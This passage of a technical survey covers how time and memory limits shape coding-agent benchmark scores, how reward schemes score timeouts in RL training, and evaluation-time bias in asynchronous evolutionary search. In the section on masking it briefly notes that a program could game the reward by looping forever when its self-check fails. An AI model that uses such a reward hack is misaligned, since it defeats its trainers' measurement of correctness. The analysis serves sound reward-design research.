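| Sonnet 5 | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |

The 3.0 scores come from the Terminal-Bench team and the 4.0 scores from Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which gives margins of about 3 to 4 points for these models. Only Fable 5's change is clearly larger than the noise. It moved from just behind GPT-5.6 Sol to 7 points ahead.

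These changes don't measure the effect of the new limits alone, because the developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. Removing tasks probably explains little of Fable 5's gain. It had solved an average of 25 out of 74 tasks, and the latest models always solved two of the tasks that were removed. If Fable 5 had solved those two and none of the other six, it would have had 23 out of the remaining 66, or 35%. The rest of its gain must come from some mixture of repaired tasks, larger budgets, different model settings and chance. A rerun of 4.0 with the old limits would show how much the budgets contributed.

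By late November 2026, the current version of Terminal-Bench was 4.1. Under the numbering system introduced with 4.0, a change to agents' resources requires a new first number, and a change in the second number means that only the grading has changed, so the limits from 4.0 should still apply. The instructions for 4.1 call for five attempts at each of the 66 tasks. Under the 8-hour limit, a model that hung on every attempt could occupy containers for a total of 2,640 hours.

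A task with a long time limit can still have a shorter limit on each command. Zheng and colleagues found that shell commands took 4 to 6 seconds on average. A default limit of ten minutes per command would stop a hanging test and return control to the agent with more than seven hours left. The agent could request a longer limit to compile something large.

### Tight limits or generous ones

Some developers may prefer tight limits because efficiency is part of doing a job well. A program that needs 64 GB of memory is useless on a laptop with 16 GB, and a company that runs thousands of agents pays for every gigabyte it reserves. Without limits, an agent can make up for a poor method by using more hardware. A test with tight limits is also fair in the way a timed exam is, if every entrant faces the same limits.

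A hard memory limit is a crude measure of efficiency. Under a 2 GB limit, an agent that uses 1.9 GB for an hour passes, while one that uses 200 MB for an hour and 2.1 GB for one second fails, despite using far less memory overall. Comparing agents under a limit is also fair only if they all know the limit and face the same enforcement. In Anthropic's case, the same recommended amounts led to kills on one system but not on another. A model that avoids large packages out of habit also hasn't shown that it can adapt to a small machine, since it might have done the same on a large one.

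Generous limits are better for finding out whether an agent can do a task at all, especially when the task is long. In June 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released a separate set of challenges in which agents build whole programs from scratch, with no limits on time or resources. Each challenge takes days and costs roughly $1,000 or more, so limits that seemed ample for earlier tasks would end most attempts before they produced anything to grade.

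When limits are generous, a success rate alone doesn't show how much an agent wasted. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both solved 58.2% of tasks, but a full run cost $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Opus 5, and solved less than a quarter as many tasks. The leaderboard lists cost and tokens beside the scores, so readers can see these differences without the benchmark failing the expensive runs. It would be more informative if it also listed running time and peak memory, because a model can use few tokens to start a command that needs 60 GB of memory.

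Generous limits with published resource use therefore seem better for comparing what models can do. Tight limits make more sense when the agent will work under them in actual use, and the task description should then state them. Running the same tasks at two or three memory limits would serve both purposes, but would require two or three times as many runs. It would also help show when a benchmark needs recalibrating. Anthropic's threefold setting suited one Claude model on the tasks of 2025, but a newer model that runs larger tests or starts more processes at once could reach the same limit much more often.

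## How the scoring of a timeout changes what is rewarded

An overly tight time limit lowers benchmark scores, but in training it also changes the model, because the harness assigns each timeout a reward and training uses that reward to update the model.

### The usual reward

The usual reward for a program is 1 if it is correct and finishes within the limit, and 0 otherwise. Let C be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, T the running time and L the limit. Then

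R = C × [T ≤ L]

where the bracket equals 1 if the program finishes in time and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model tends to solve a problem in a particular way, such as checking every subset, and programs of this kind are correct with probability p. R is 1 only when both conditions hold, so its expected value is the probability of both together:

E[R] = P(C = 1 and T ≤ L) = p × F(L)

Here F(L) is the fraction of the correct programs that finish within L. A method that is always correct but never finishes in time (p = 1, F(L) = 0) has an expected reward of zero, the same as a method that is always wrong (p = 0). No amount of sampling can distinguish the two by their rewards. Similarly, a method that is correct 90% of the time, but whose correct programs finish in time only half the time, has an expected reward of 0.45, the same as a method that is correct 45% of the time and always finishes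 in time.

The product can also rank a less accurate method above a more accurate one. Suppose a simple, slow method is correct 90% of the time and 40% of its correct programs finish, while a complicated, fast method is correct 50% of the time and always finishes. The slow method's average reward is 0.36 and the fast one's is 0.50, so training favours the method that is wrong more often. The slow method gets the higher reward if the time limit is long enough for at least 56% of its correct programs to finish.

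Most harnesses run many tests and fail the program if even one times out. If a slow program has a 95% chance of finishing each of 20 tests in time, and the tests are independent, it finishes all 20 in time only 36% of the time.

### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose a model generates eight answers to a problem during group-relative training. Two are fast and correct, two are correct but too slow, and four are wrong. The advantage here is each answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, to keep the arithmetic simple.

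Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is also a real training method. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a 2025 paper, criticises the division because it weights problems differently according to their difficulty. If one answer in eight passes, the division raises its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65, but if four pass, it raises the advantage of each only from 0.5 to 1. Chambon and colleagues also leave it out, partly because it would magnify an isolated difference in reward caused by a single timing fluctuation.

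| Answers | True labels | Timeouts scored as failures | Timeouts masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fast and correct | +0.5 | +0.75 | +2/3 |
| Two slow and correct | +0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Four wrong | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1/3 |

Consider eight answers, four of them correct, where two of the correct ones time out. With true labels, the mean reward is 0.5. If timeouts count as failures, the mean falls to 0.25. Training then discourages the slow correct answers as much as the wrong ones, and it discourages the wrong ones only half as much as it would with true labels. Masking excludes the two timed-out answers from the update, so the mean of the remaining six is 1/3.

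*iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a model trained to write chip designs and code for graphics processors, gives the formula for masking. Let mᵢ be 1 if the harness could judge answer i and 0 if it couldn't. Then

μ = (sum of mᵢrᵢ) / (sum of mᵢ)

Aᵢ = mᵢ × (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where σ also comes only from the judged answers. If fewer than two remain, every advantage is zero. A tempting shortcut is to fill in each missing reward with the group's mean. That leaves the mean unchanged but makes the rewards look less spread out. In the eight-answer group σ would fall from 0.47 to 0.41, and every scaled advantage would grow by about 15%. Another shortcut is to skip the updates for the timed-out answers but still count them as zeros in the mean. The fast answers then get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so the advantages no longer cancel out.

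Now suppose the two timed-out answers are infinite loops. The harness records the same timeouts as before, so under masking the loops still get 0, which is higher than the −1/3 given to wrong answers that finished. Training makes those wrong answers less likely but applies no penalty to the loops, so loops can become a larger share of the model's output.

How good an answer must be to beat an infinite loop depends on the group. If a program finishes and is correct with probability p, its expected advantage, treating the mean as fixed, is

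p × (1 − μ) − (1 − p) × μ = p − μ

An infinite loop scores 0, which is better than a finished program's expected score whenever that program's chance of being correct, p, is below μ, the share of finished answers that pass. If 80% of the finished answers to a problem pass, a program with a 70% chance of being correct does worse on average than one that hangs. A program could exploit this by checking its own answer and looping forever if the check fails.

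If only correctness matters, a timeout should count as a failure when the program is in an infinite loop, but not when it is correct and slow. To measure how often each case occurs, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, took programs for contest problems that had exceeded their limits and reran them with 100 times as much time. Depending on the training set-up, 16% to 40% passed every test, 1% to 11% gave a wrong answer, and 42% to 68% still ran out of time. Most of the rest ran out of memory.

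They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the programs that the rerun had not settled. Counting both stages, they classified 5% to 32% of the original failures as incorrect and the rest as correct but inefficient. However, their harness ran the smallest tests first and stopped at the first failure, which caught many wrong programs before they could time out. A harness that runs large tests first would probably find fewer correct programs among its timeouts.

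### When the label depends on the machine

A program that needs 6 seconds on an idle machine passes a 10-second limit unless other work slows it by a factor of more than about 1.67. Suppose both slow answers in the group of eight are this same program, and only one runs while the machine is busy enough to make it time out. Three answers now pass and the mean is 0.375, so the copy that passes gets +0.625 and the copy that times out gets −0.375, and training pushes the probability of the same text both up and down.

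*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs that language models build from written theories, traced three timeouts to a slow period on its computer. In each case, one step exceeded a fixed 30-second limit. Another 26 runs within ten minutes of the failures succeeded, but their median time was 568 seconds, compared with 256 seconds for runs at other times. At that slowdown, any step that normally takes more than about 14 seconds would exceed the limit.

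Chambon and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by running the same 724 timing jobs, with unchanged programs, on a training computer under different amounts of added work. Without added work, 294 jobs failed to complete. This rose to 485 when the added work equalled half the computer's processor capacity, and to 613 when it equalled twice the capacity. Not all of these failures were timeouts, since some jobs ran out of memory or failed because the computer became unstable.

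This noise mostly affects slow programs. Under a 10-second limit, a program that needs 0.2 seconds fails only if the machine slows it 50-fold, while one that needs 9 seconds fails if it takes about 11% longer. Suppose the machine runs at full speed 80% of the time and at half speed 20% of the time. A correct program then gets an average reward of 1 if it needs up to 5 seconds at full speed, 0.8 if it needs between 5 and 10, and 0 if it needs more than 10.

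On an idle machine, the same limit would always reject programs that take over 10 seconds and would treat those that take 0.2 seconds and 9 seconds alike. The load adds a preference for programs that take under 5 seconds, which nobody chose and which could disappear on another machine.

More samples help with simpler noise, but they don't remove this preference. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models reward errors with two rates, one for correct answers that lose their reward and one for wrong answers that receive it. If every correct answer has the same 10% chance of losing its reward, all correct answers still earn 0.9 on average. Under load, slower correct programs are more likely to lose their reward, so they earn less on average than faster ones. Rerunning timed-out programs on an idle machine with the same limit identifies those that timed out because of the load, since only those will now pass.

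Harness faults also become more likely as the number of tests grows. Chambon and colleagues point out that if a fault affects each test with probability f, the chance that it affects at least one of n tests is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 0.1% and 150 tests, that chance is 13.9%.

Their system retries a failed test on the remote service and may then run it locally. For a correctness test, it accepts the local verdict. For a speed test, it records a local success as a 10-second timeout, because local times aren't comparable. *Code-A1* gives a zero after repeated faults, on the grounds that all the answers in a group then share the same reward and so have zero advantage. That is true if the fault affects the whole group. If it affects one answer in eight and some of the others pass, that answer is scored as if it were wrong.

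### A timeout as a partial measurement

If a harness kills a program at 10 seconds, the program might have needed 10.1 seconds or might never have finished. Statisticians call such a measurement censored, meaning they know only that the true value exceeds some limit. Recording the time as exactly 10 seconds makes slow programs look faster than they are. For example, a program that takes 1 second on each of two tests and hangs on a third would average 4 seconds, and would look better than one that takes 5 seconds on all three.

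Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, criticise earlier benchmarks for this error. Their own benchmark, ENAMEL, gives a correct program the score

f = max(T − t, 0) / (T − t*)

where T is the time limit, t is the program's time on its slowest test, and t* is the same figure for an expert's reference solution. If the limit is 10 seconds and the reference takes 2, a program that takes 6 seconds scores 0.5 and one that takes 9.9 scores 0.0125. Anything that reaches the limit scores 0, so the unknown part of the running time makes no difference.

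This score also does not drop sharply at the time limit. If machine load slows a program from 9.9 seconds to 10.1, the program loses 0.0125 instead of the whole reward. Load can still lower the scores of faster programs, so Qiu and colleagues repeat each test and combine the times with a method that resists outliers.

If all the tests were large, most slow programs would score zero, even if some were much faster than others. ENAMEL therefore has several levels, with inputs that grow at each level but the same time limit. In one problem, the program computes the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Level 0 uses n up to 10, and the next three levels go up to 30, 9,000 and 10,000. Simple recursion, which recomputes the same numbers many times, can pass level 0. A loop that stores the last two numbers gets further, and the top levels require cleverer mathematics.

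When a program times out at one level, the harness skips the higher levels. The efficiency score is a weighted average over the levels above 0, so a program that passes level 0 and times out later still counts as correct, with a low efficiency score, while one that loops forever on small inputs fails level 0 and counts as wrong. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 0.83 for correctness and 0.45 for efficiency.

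### A task that ended and one that was cut off

Reinforcement learning had this problem before language models wrote code. Many of its methods estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues found that what this estimate should be when time runs out depends on why there is a limit.

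If the time limit is part of the task, rewards after it don't count, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. One published example is a game in which the agent can stay put for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every further step. The best strategy is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent without a clock can't learn this, because the last moment looks the same as every other.

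If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the cut-off is an interruption. The agent could have earned more, so training should add the estimated value of the last situation. The learning target for the final step changes from r, the reward for that step, to

r + γ × v(s′)

where v(s′) is the estimated value of the situation it reached and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count less. Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright and γ is 0.99. If it never falls, its future is worth 100, but treating the cut-off as the end would put the value at 0. With the correction, a one-legged robot that trained in runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. When the limit was part of the task and the robot could see the clock, it learned to dive forward just before time ran out.

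If a programming problem states a time limit, the limit is part of the task, so a timeout is a real failure and the model should see the limit in the prompt. If the limit exists only to free the worker, scoring a timeout as zero counts an unfinished run as a wrong answer.

However, a model that writes a program in one go has no decisions left to make when the program starts. A timeout leaves the verdict on the program unknown, so the equivalent of v(s′) is the probability that the program is correct. A harness could use one average probability for all timeouts. If it gave each timed-out answer in the eight-answer group a reward of 0.35, within the range of the 100-fold rerun, the timed-out answers would get about +0.01 and the wrong ones −0.34. This is almost the same as masking, and infinite loops would likewise go unpenalized. A better estimate would require examining each program, and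 Pardo and colleagues warn that their correction needs reliable predictions.

Agents fit the analogy better, since an agent that runs out of time could have gone on working. Group-relative training usually has no value estimate to add, but the harness can test whatever code the agent has written so far. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Master* and found that 24.3% of the cut-off attempts had already solved the task. They also told the agent after every turn how many steps remained. Pardo and colleagues' jumping game shows why that count matters even without value estimates, since an agent needs some kind of clock to time its last move.

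### Fast programs and short ones

A time limit favours fast programs, which are often longer than slow ones. The simplest Fibonacci program is a few lines of recursion, but its running time grows exponentially. Another ENAMEL problem asks whether any rotation of one string appears inside another. Trying each rotation takes little code, while the expert's solution first builds an index of the longer string. On problems like these, a tighter limit pushes the model towards longer programs.

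A preference for fast programs coincides with a preference for short ones when every part of a program runs about once, because running time then grows with length. A formula with 200 operations takes about twice as long to evaluate as one with 100. The two preferences can also coincide when the measured time includes the time the model spends writing. At 50 tokens a second, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens has used 200 seconds before any of its code runs.

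Training can also favour certain lengths for reasons unrelated to time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that the original form of GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length. With an advantage of −0.25, each token in a 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token answer. This favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the correct ones. Dividing by a constant instead removes the effect. If answers change length during training, researchers should check for this effect before they attribute the change to the time limit.

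### Speed as part of correctness

There is a strong case for scoring every timeout as a failure. A program that needs 3,600 years to finish gives its user no answer. Many problems are also easy without a time limit. A program could break a code by trying every key, or play perfect chess by exploring every possible game. Contest problems state input sizes and time limits for this reason, so a program that is too slow hasn't solved the problem. The harness also can't check the output of a program that doesn't finish, so rewarding that program would mean guessing that its answer would have been correct.

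Models also seem to need pressure to write fast code, because brute force is often the easiest way to earn a reward that ignores speed. In the benchmarks that *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews, generated code is generally slower than good human solutions. Chambon and colleagues cite a test on real software in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct changes 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speed-up.

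This argument is convincing when the limit comes from the task. It is much weaker when the harness's designers chose 10 seconds to keep their workers free, since the same program might be useful in an overnight job. Even when a slow program should fail, it need not score the same as a wrong one. A slow correct program can check the output of faster ones on small inputs, and speeding it up may be easier than starting again from a wrong method.

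### Choosing a score

| Treatment of a timeout | What it encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Programs that finish comfortably within the limit | Correct slow methods score the same as wrong ones |
| Masking | Neither slow methods nor fast ones directly | Hanging can do better than a wrong answer |
| Partial credit | Methods that work on at least some inputs | Wrong programs can earn credit too |
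| Rerun with a longer limit | Correct methods, including slower ones | Hanging programs use far more worker time |
| Separate labels for time and memory | Depends on the reward for each label | The harness sees only the limit that the program reaches first |

Masking makes most sense for faults unrelated to the program. *iCoder-27B* retries answers affected by any of a fixed list of system faults and masks those it still can't judge. Song and colleagues mask attempts whose containers failed to start, but not attempts that ran out of time. Epoch AI describes a similar rule for a coding-agent leaderboard that counts agents' timeouts as failures and excludes infrastructure errors. *DeepSWE Preview*, which describes another coding agent, goes further and masks attempts that reach 20 minutes, the maximum number of steps or the maximum length.

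Masking slow attempts also changes which problems the model learns from. So does keeping whichever attempts finish first, which *T1* (2026) warns can favour faster tasks. *DUET* (2026) is a method that stops long answers while the model is still writing them. To counter this kind of bias, it lets a random fraction ε of the unfinished answers continue and multiplies their weight by 1/ε, so that they also represent the answers it stopped.

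If every timeout gets partial credit of 0.5, the reward favors an infinite loop over a wrong answer even more than masking does. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving an unfinished attempt half credit only if its code passes all the tests. Li and colleagues study a reward equal to the share of tests passed. A slow program that passes seven tests out of ten then earns 0.7, but so does a wrong program that passes only the seven easy ones. Adding separate points for speed can also reward fast programs that are wrong, so Chambon and colleagues recommend rewards that require correctness first.

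After a rerun, the harness can also give partial credit, such as 0.5 to programs that pass only with the longer limit. In the group of eight, the fast answers then get +0.625, the slow correct ones +0.125 and the wrong ones −0.375. If the slow answers are infinite loops instead, they get −0.25, the same as the wrong ones. Most people would want this ordering, but it takes much more worker time. In the earlier batch of 1,000 programs, rerunning the 20 hanging programs for 100 seconds each would add 2,000 worker-seconds to a total of 396. A harness could borrow DUET's approach, rerun a random tenth of the timeouts with ten times the weight, and mask the rest. That would add only about 200 worker-seconds, but the updates would be noisier.

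Separate labels help because a timeout can hide a memory problem. In the 100-fold rerun by Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 5% to 14% of the programs ran out of memory once they had more time. A program that allocates 50 MB per second reaches a 4 GB limit after 80 seconds, so a harness with a 10-second limit records a timeout. Giving a program half credit for being "slow but correct" would be a mistake if it could never finish in the available memory.

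## Experiments in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, makes new ones by changing or combining the better ones, and drops the worse ones. A random change can easily break a loop's exit condition, so researchers who evolved programs had to deal with runaway candidates long before language models wrote code. They usually capped how much work a program could do. Around 1990, John Koza, who popularised genetic programming (evolutionary search over programs), evolved plans for stacking blocks. His system stopped any single loop after 25 passes and allowed a total of 100 passes across all the loops in one test. Without the second cap, three nested loops of 25 passes each could make 15,625 passes. Martin, Bertels and Tauritz (2015), in *Asynchronous Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms*, still describe limits and penalties as common ways to control running time in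 genetic programming.

Running time can also affect which programs survive when none of them reaches a limit, because programs that finish sooner can reproduce sooner.

### Processor time in Tierra

In Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray presented in 1991, programs copy themselves within a shared block of memory, with occasional random errors. Tierra doesn't score them, and those that copy themselves most often become common. A successful program keeps copying itself forever, so a time limit would make no sense. Instead, the programs take turns on the processor. According to *Mortality*, part of Tierra's documentation, when memory fills to a set level, such as 80%, a routine called the reaper starts killing programs to make room for new ones. It takes them from the top of a queue that new programs join at the bottom.

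Ray (1995) explains how Tierra divides processor time. The number of instructions a program may run in each turn can be proportional to its length n raised to a chosen power p. Copying a program takes work roughly proportional to its length, so the number of turns needed for one copy is proportional to

n / nᵖ = n¹⁻ᵖ

If every turn is equally long (p = 0), a program of 80 instructions needs twice as many turns as one of 40, so selection favours small programs. With p = 1, both need the same number of turns. With p = 2, the longer program needs half as many turns as the shorter one, so selection favours large programs.

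*Macro-Evolution*, another part of the documentation, describes how the kind of program that evolved in long runs depended on one exponent in the scheduler. When it was set to favour small programs, many small parasites evolved, which lack copying code and run a neighbour's instead. When it was set to favour large programs, they usually grew steadily to several hundred instructions, but in one run they passed 23,000. The longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, used the neutral setting.

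### How finishing first becomes an advantage

Most evolutionary searches score their candidates, and many run them in parallel. A synchronous search waits for every score in a generation before breeding the next one. Suppose such a search has ten workers and ten candidates, nine of which take 1 minute to evaluate and one of which takes 10. The generation takes 10 minutes, and the workers are busy for only 19 of the 100 worker-minutes.

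An asynchronous search avoids this waste by using each result as soon as it arrives and immediately giving the free worker a new candidate. This can give quick candidates an advantage:

1. A quick candidate and a slow one start at the same time.
2. After 1 minute, the quick one returns. If its score is better than that of a randomly chosen member of the population, it takes that member's place and can become a parent.
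3. Its first child can start at once and return a minute later. By the tenth minute, there may be nine generations of descendants.
4. The slow candidate returns and has to compete with these descendants. It may lose even if it was better than the original quick candidate and would have had better descendants.

This is evaluation-time bias. It can occur even if no program times out and the harness scores every candidate correctly.

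The bias depends on children taking about as long to run as their parents, and on some candidates scoring better than others. If all scores are equal and new candidates replace random members of the population, finishing sooner gives no lasting advantage, because each finished evaluation leads to one new child whose parent is picked at random. If 30% of the population is slow, about 30% of new children are slow, and after a delay about 30% of results come from slow candidates.

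The initial population is an exception. Suppose half of all random candidates are quick, and the search takes the first ten results as its initial population. Each of the ten workers runs quick candidates until it gets a slow one, so together they return about ten quick results, on average, before any slow candidate finishes. On average, about 82% of the initial population is then quick.

### When the bias appears

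In 2011, Mouadh Yagoubi and colleagues artificially slowed evaluation in good regions of the search space and found that results improved. They suspected that the delay had kept the search from settling too early. A follow-up in 2012 found that asynchronous searches avoided slow regions even when these contained good solutions.

Eric Scott and Kenneth De Jong studied more systematically whether evolutionary search favors candidates that are quick to evaluate. In one of their 2015 experiments, each candidate was a number that determined how long its evaluation took, and all candidates had the same score. They expected quick candidates to take over, but found no bias toward them.

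Another 2015 study simulated a search on a landscape with two valleys, where lower points were better solutions. It used 5,000 simulations for each rule about evaluation times, each with ten workers, a population of ten and 1,000 steps. Karns and Desell (2025), in *Evaluation Time Bias in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms*, rebuilt this experiment from its description and ran a million simulations per rule. With equally deep valleys, half of the runs ended in each valley when every evaluation took the same time or when evaluation time depended only on the score. When one valley was quicker to evaluate, 74% of runs ended there. These results closely matched the original ones.

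One of the 2015 results did not replicate. When Scott and De Jong gave every point the same score but different evaluation times, their final candidates clustered around both valleys. Karns and Desell repeated the test and found only the random scatter of the initial population. The published algorithm should produce that scatter, since a new candidate enters the population only if it scores better than a current member.

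In 2016, Scott and De Jong showed that the bias arises when scores and evaluation times both vary across the search space. Scott, Coletti and colleagues report in *Avoiding Excess Computation in Asynchronous Evolutionary Algorithms* that the bias was sometimes strongest while the initial population was filling up. Karns and Desell found that crossover, which combines parts of two parents, made the bias stronger. Scattering the initial population more widely reduced the bias when the valleys were equally deep, but could increase it when they weren't.

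Scott and De Jong chose the two-valley function to make the bias easy to see. With equally deep valleys, the published formula cuts evaluation time almost to zero at the bottom of the quick valley and doubles it at the bottom of the slow one. The simulations therefore show how the bias works, but the 74% figure isn't an estimate of its size in real searches.

### Attempts to correct it

Scott and colleagues' remedy, SWEET ("Selection whilE EvaluaTing"), lets candidates reproduce while workers are still evaluating them. This works because many asynchronous searches choose parents at random from the population and use scores only to decide which candidates stay in it, so a candidate doesn't need a score to become a parent.

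To test this, they simulated a population that started with one good candidate and 49 poor ones that ran 100 times as fast. Candidates could be copied but not changed. The good one took over the population in a median of 505.5 time units with SWEET and 621.5 without it, or 19% sooner. Most of the benefit came early in the run.

Researchers also tested SWEET by evolving controllers for a simulated racing car, scoring each by how far it drove before crashing. Good controllers took longer to evaluate because they stayed on the track longer. SWEET found the best single controller, but over ten runs per method the typical results were about the same (p = 0.8). The later journal version, *Avoiding excess computation in asynchronous evolutionary algorithms*, covers six simulated problems and three applications. It reports that SWEET did better than the ordinary method when good candidates were slow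 to evaluate. When good candidates were quick to evaluate, SWEET did about as well or better, but its results varied a lot.

Tomohiro Harada's method counts how often each candidate has been a parent and breeds from those with the lowest counts. A child starts with the average of its parents' counts, so members of a family that has already reproduced many times are selected later. Karns and Desell propose a simpler change, waiting for every member of the initial population to finish before running asynchronously.

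They compared all three corrections on the two-valley problem. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in the worse valley when the better one was 1.5 times as deep.

| Correction | Worse valley is slower | Equal times | Worse valley is quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 39% | 64% |
| Wait for the initial population | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| SWEET | 34% | 40% | 45% |
| Harada's counter | 34% | 39% | 45% |

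Without a correction, making the worse valley quicker raised its share by 25 percentage points. The corrections cut this increase to between 5 and 9 points. But the bias helped when the worse valley was slower, and the corrections removed most of that benefit too. Someone who doesn't know whether good candidates tend to be quick or slow can use a correction to make the outcome depend less on running time, but the correction won't always improve the result.

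SWEET could also choose runaway programs as parents, since it can select programs that are still under evaluation, and runaway programs stay there the longest. In the earlier batch of 1,000 programs, the hanging ones took about half of the worker time, so about half of the programs under evaluation at a typical moment would be hanging. A search that uses SWEET on generated programs should probably exclude any candidate that has already run much longer than usual.

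Singh, Lyu and Desell, in *Repopulation Frequency as a Driving Factor in Bias Correction* (2026), tested SWEET and Harada's counter on a more realistic problem. Their system evolves networks of mathematical operations that forecast sensor readings from aircraft, a coal power plant and a wind turbine. It divides the population into ten "islands" of ten networks each, which mostly breed separately. At regular intervals, it can empty the worst island and refill it with mutated copies of the best network from the best island.

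They tested each correction alone, both together and neither, with five refill intervals and with no refilling. They ran each of these 24 combinations ten times per dataset, with 10,000 evaluations per run. Without refilling, the corrections did not significantly reduce the forecasting error, whether used alone or together. Refilling every 50 evaluations without either correction reduced the average error by 23% on the coal data (p = 0.0006), 6% on the aircraft data (p = 0.12) and 1% on the wind data (p = 0.02). Adding Harada's counter increased the reduction on the aircraft data to 13% (p = 0.005).

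These p-values need some caution because each dataset had 23 comparisons with the same baseline. A standard adjustment for this would require p below about 0.002. Only four conditions meet this threshold, all on the coal data with refills every 50 or 150 evaluations.

Singh and colleagues argue that refilling works by interrupting the bias before it builds up. They found that the average network on the coal data grew from 59 connections to 143 with frequent refills. This fits their explanation, since larger networks usually take longer to evaluate. However, copying the best network into the worst island could help even if every evaluation took the same time. Running the same comparison with a synchronous search, which has no such bias, would help separate the two explanations.

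### Using the bias to keep programs small

Programs in genetic programming tend to grow without getting better, a problem known as bloat. Large programs waste computing time, and overgrown formulas fitted to data may also match its random noise. Some researchers therefore welcome a preference for programs that run quickly.

Martin and colleagues gave each candidate an inherited evaluation time of up to 50 seconds. The population's average stayed near 25 seconds in a synchronous search but fell to about 1.5 seconds in an asynchronous search with many workers. They think asynchronous search has an advantage over an ordinary penalty for size or slowness, because it compares candidates only by score and never discards the best one for being slow. But evaluation time had no effect on quality in this experiment, so the search could become faster without lowering quality.

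*It is Time for New Perspectives on How to Fight Bloat* (Fernández de Vega, Olague and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that scores each generation of programs, sorts them by running time, divides them into equal groups, and allows breeding only within each group. The system was tested on a standard problem, deciding whether the number of ones among 12 bits is even, with 30 runs of 50 generations. Using more groups made the programs smaller, down to about a third of their usual size, and slightly lowered their scores.

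The smaller programs probably result from the equal group sizes. In ordinary breeding, large programs can crowd out small ones. With eight groups, the quickest eighth always produces an eighth of the next generation. This is a deliberate rule, so it also works when the programs run one after another. So far, the evidence comes from a single problem.

In genetic programming, a program's running time depends on the operations it uses as well as its length. For example, 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x is longer than sin(x) but simpler to compute. In *Time Control or Size Control?*, Sambo, Azad and colleagues adapted four established methods for limiting program size to limit evaluation time instead. They tested both versions on finding formulas that fit data. Limiting time gave more accurate formulas than limiting size in 17 of 20 combinations of method and problem.

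In *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing*, Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021) made formulas race to enter the population. Up to 50 ran at once, and each could enter as soon as it finished if it was accurate enough. On all six problems, the final populations were more accurate on new data than those from standard genetic programming or from a method that strictly limits size. Their formulas were smaller than the standard ones on five problems, but larger than those produced under the strict size limit.

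On a problem about aircraft noise, the best formula from the race scored 25% higher than the best one from the standard method and was 47% smaller. On an artificial problem, the race's best formula scored only 0.1% higher and was 11% smaller. The race also reached the standard method's average training score with 11% to 40% fewer evaluations.

Sambo and colleagues attribute these gains to the advantage the race gives simple formulas. But running 50 formulas at once also changes the search in other ways, such as delaying when each result can affect breeding. They could test their explanation by giving each formula a random delay unrelated to its running time. If the gains disappeared, the preference for quick formulas would be the likely cause.

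Whether the pressure helps depends mainly on what programs do with the extra time. In formula fitting, they often use it to compute needless terms or complicated functions that fit noise. In the car experiment, extra time meant the controller was driving further. A search may also need to pass through slow programs to reach a fast one, for example by first finding a correct brute-force method and then improving it.

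### Searches in which a language model writes the programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, work asynchronously, so they meet one of the conditions for evaluation-time bias. But the experiments described above used random mutation and crossover. A language model could weaken the bias because it can replace a whole algorithm in one step, so a child's running time may depend little on its parent's.

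The time the model takes to write a program also narrows the gap between quick and slow candidates. If writing takes 30 seconds, a program that runs for 0.2 seconds needs 30.2 seconds per round, and one that runs for 10 seconds needs 40. The quick family can then go through about 1.3 times as many generations per hour, compared with 50 times as many if writing took no time. If the programs instead run for 10 minutes and an hour, the quick family still goes through nearly six times as many. The bias is therefore more likely to matter in searches with long evaluations, such as those that train a machine-learning model for each candidate.

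A bias towards quick programs may also affect the prompts. *The Impact of Asynchrony on Parallel Model-Based EAs* (2023) studies searches that learn the structure of a problem from their own population, which may be biased towards quick candidates. FunSearch doesn't retrain its language model during the search, but if most of the earlier programs in its prompts are quick, the model may imitate their methods.

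Because FunSearch discards programs that time out, they never appear in later prompts. This has much the same effect on the search as giving them the lowest possible score. It can put families of slow programs at a disadvantage, though it doesn't directly discourage the model from writing programs that time out, as a reward of zero would in training. Suppose a child's running time is equally likely to fall anywhere within 20% of its parent's, and the limit is 10 seconds. A parent that takes 5 seconds loses no children to the limit. One that takes 9 seconds has children that take between 7.2 and 10.8 seconds, and loses 22% of them.

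AlphaEvolve leaves more of the scoring to its users, who supply a function that runs each candidate and returns one or more numbers, so they can decide how to score slow candidates. The system can also test candidates in stages, so that only those that do well on small tests go on to more demanding ones. A short time limit on the first stage would stop an infinite loop early, while later stages could still give a promising slow program hours to run. When the aim is to make code faster, as in AlphaEvolve's work on software for Google's AI chips, favoring quick candidates is part of the task.

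Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of its islands and restarts each with a top program from one of the others. This might limit evaluation-time bias, but it can't bring back families of slow programs that have already died out on the surviving islands. FunSearch also favours shorter programs among those with the same scores. Its developers can adjust or switch off that preference, whereas evaluation-time bias can change whenever they add workers or move to a different machine.

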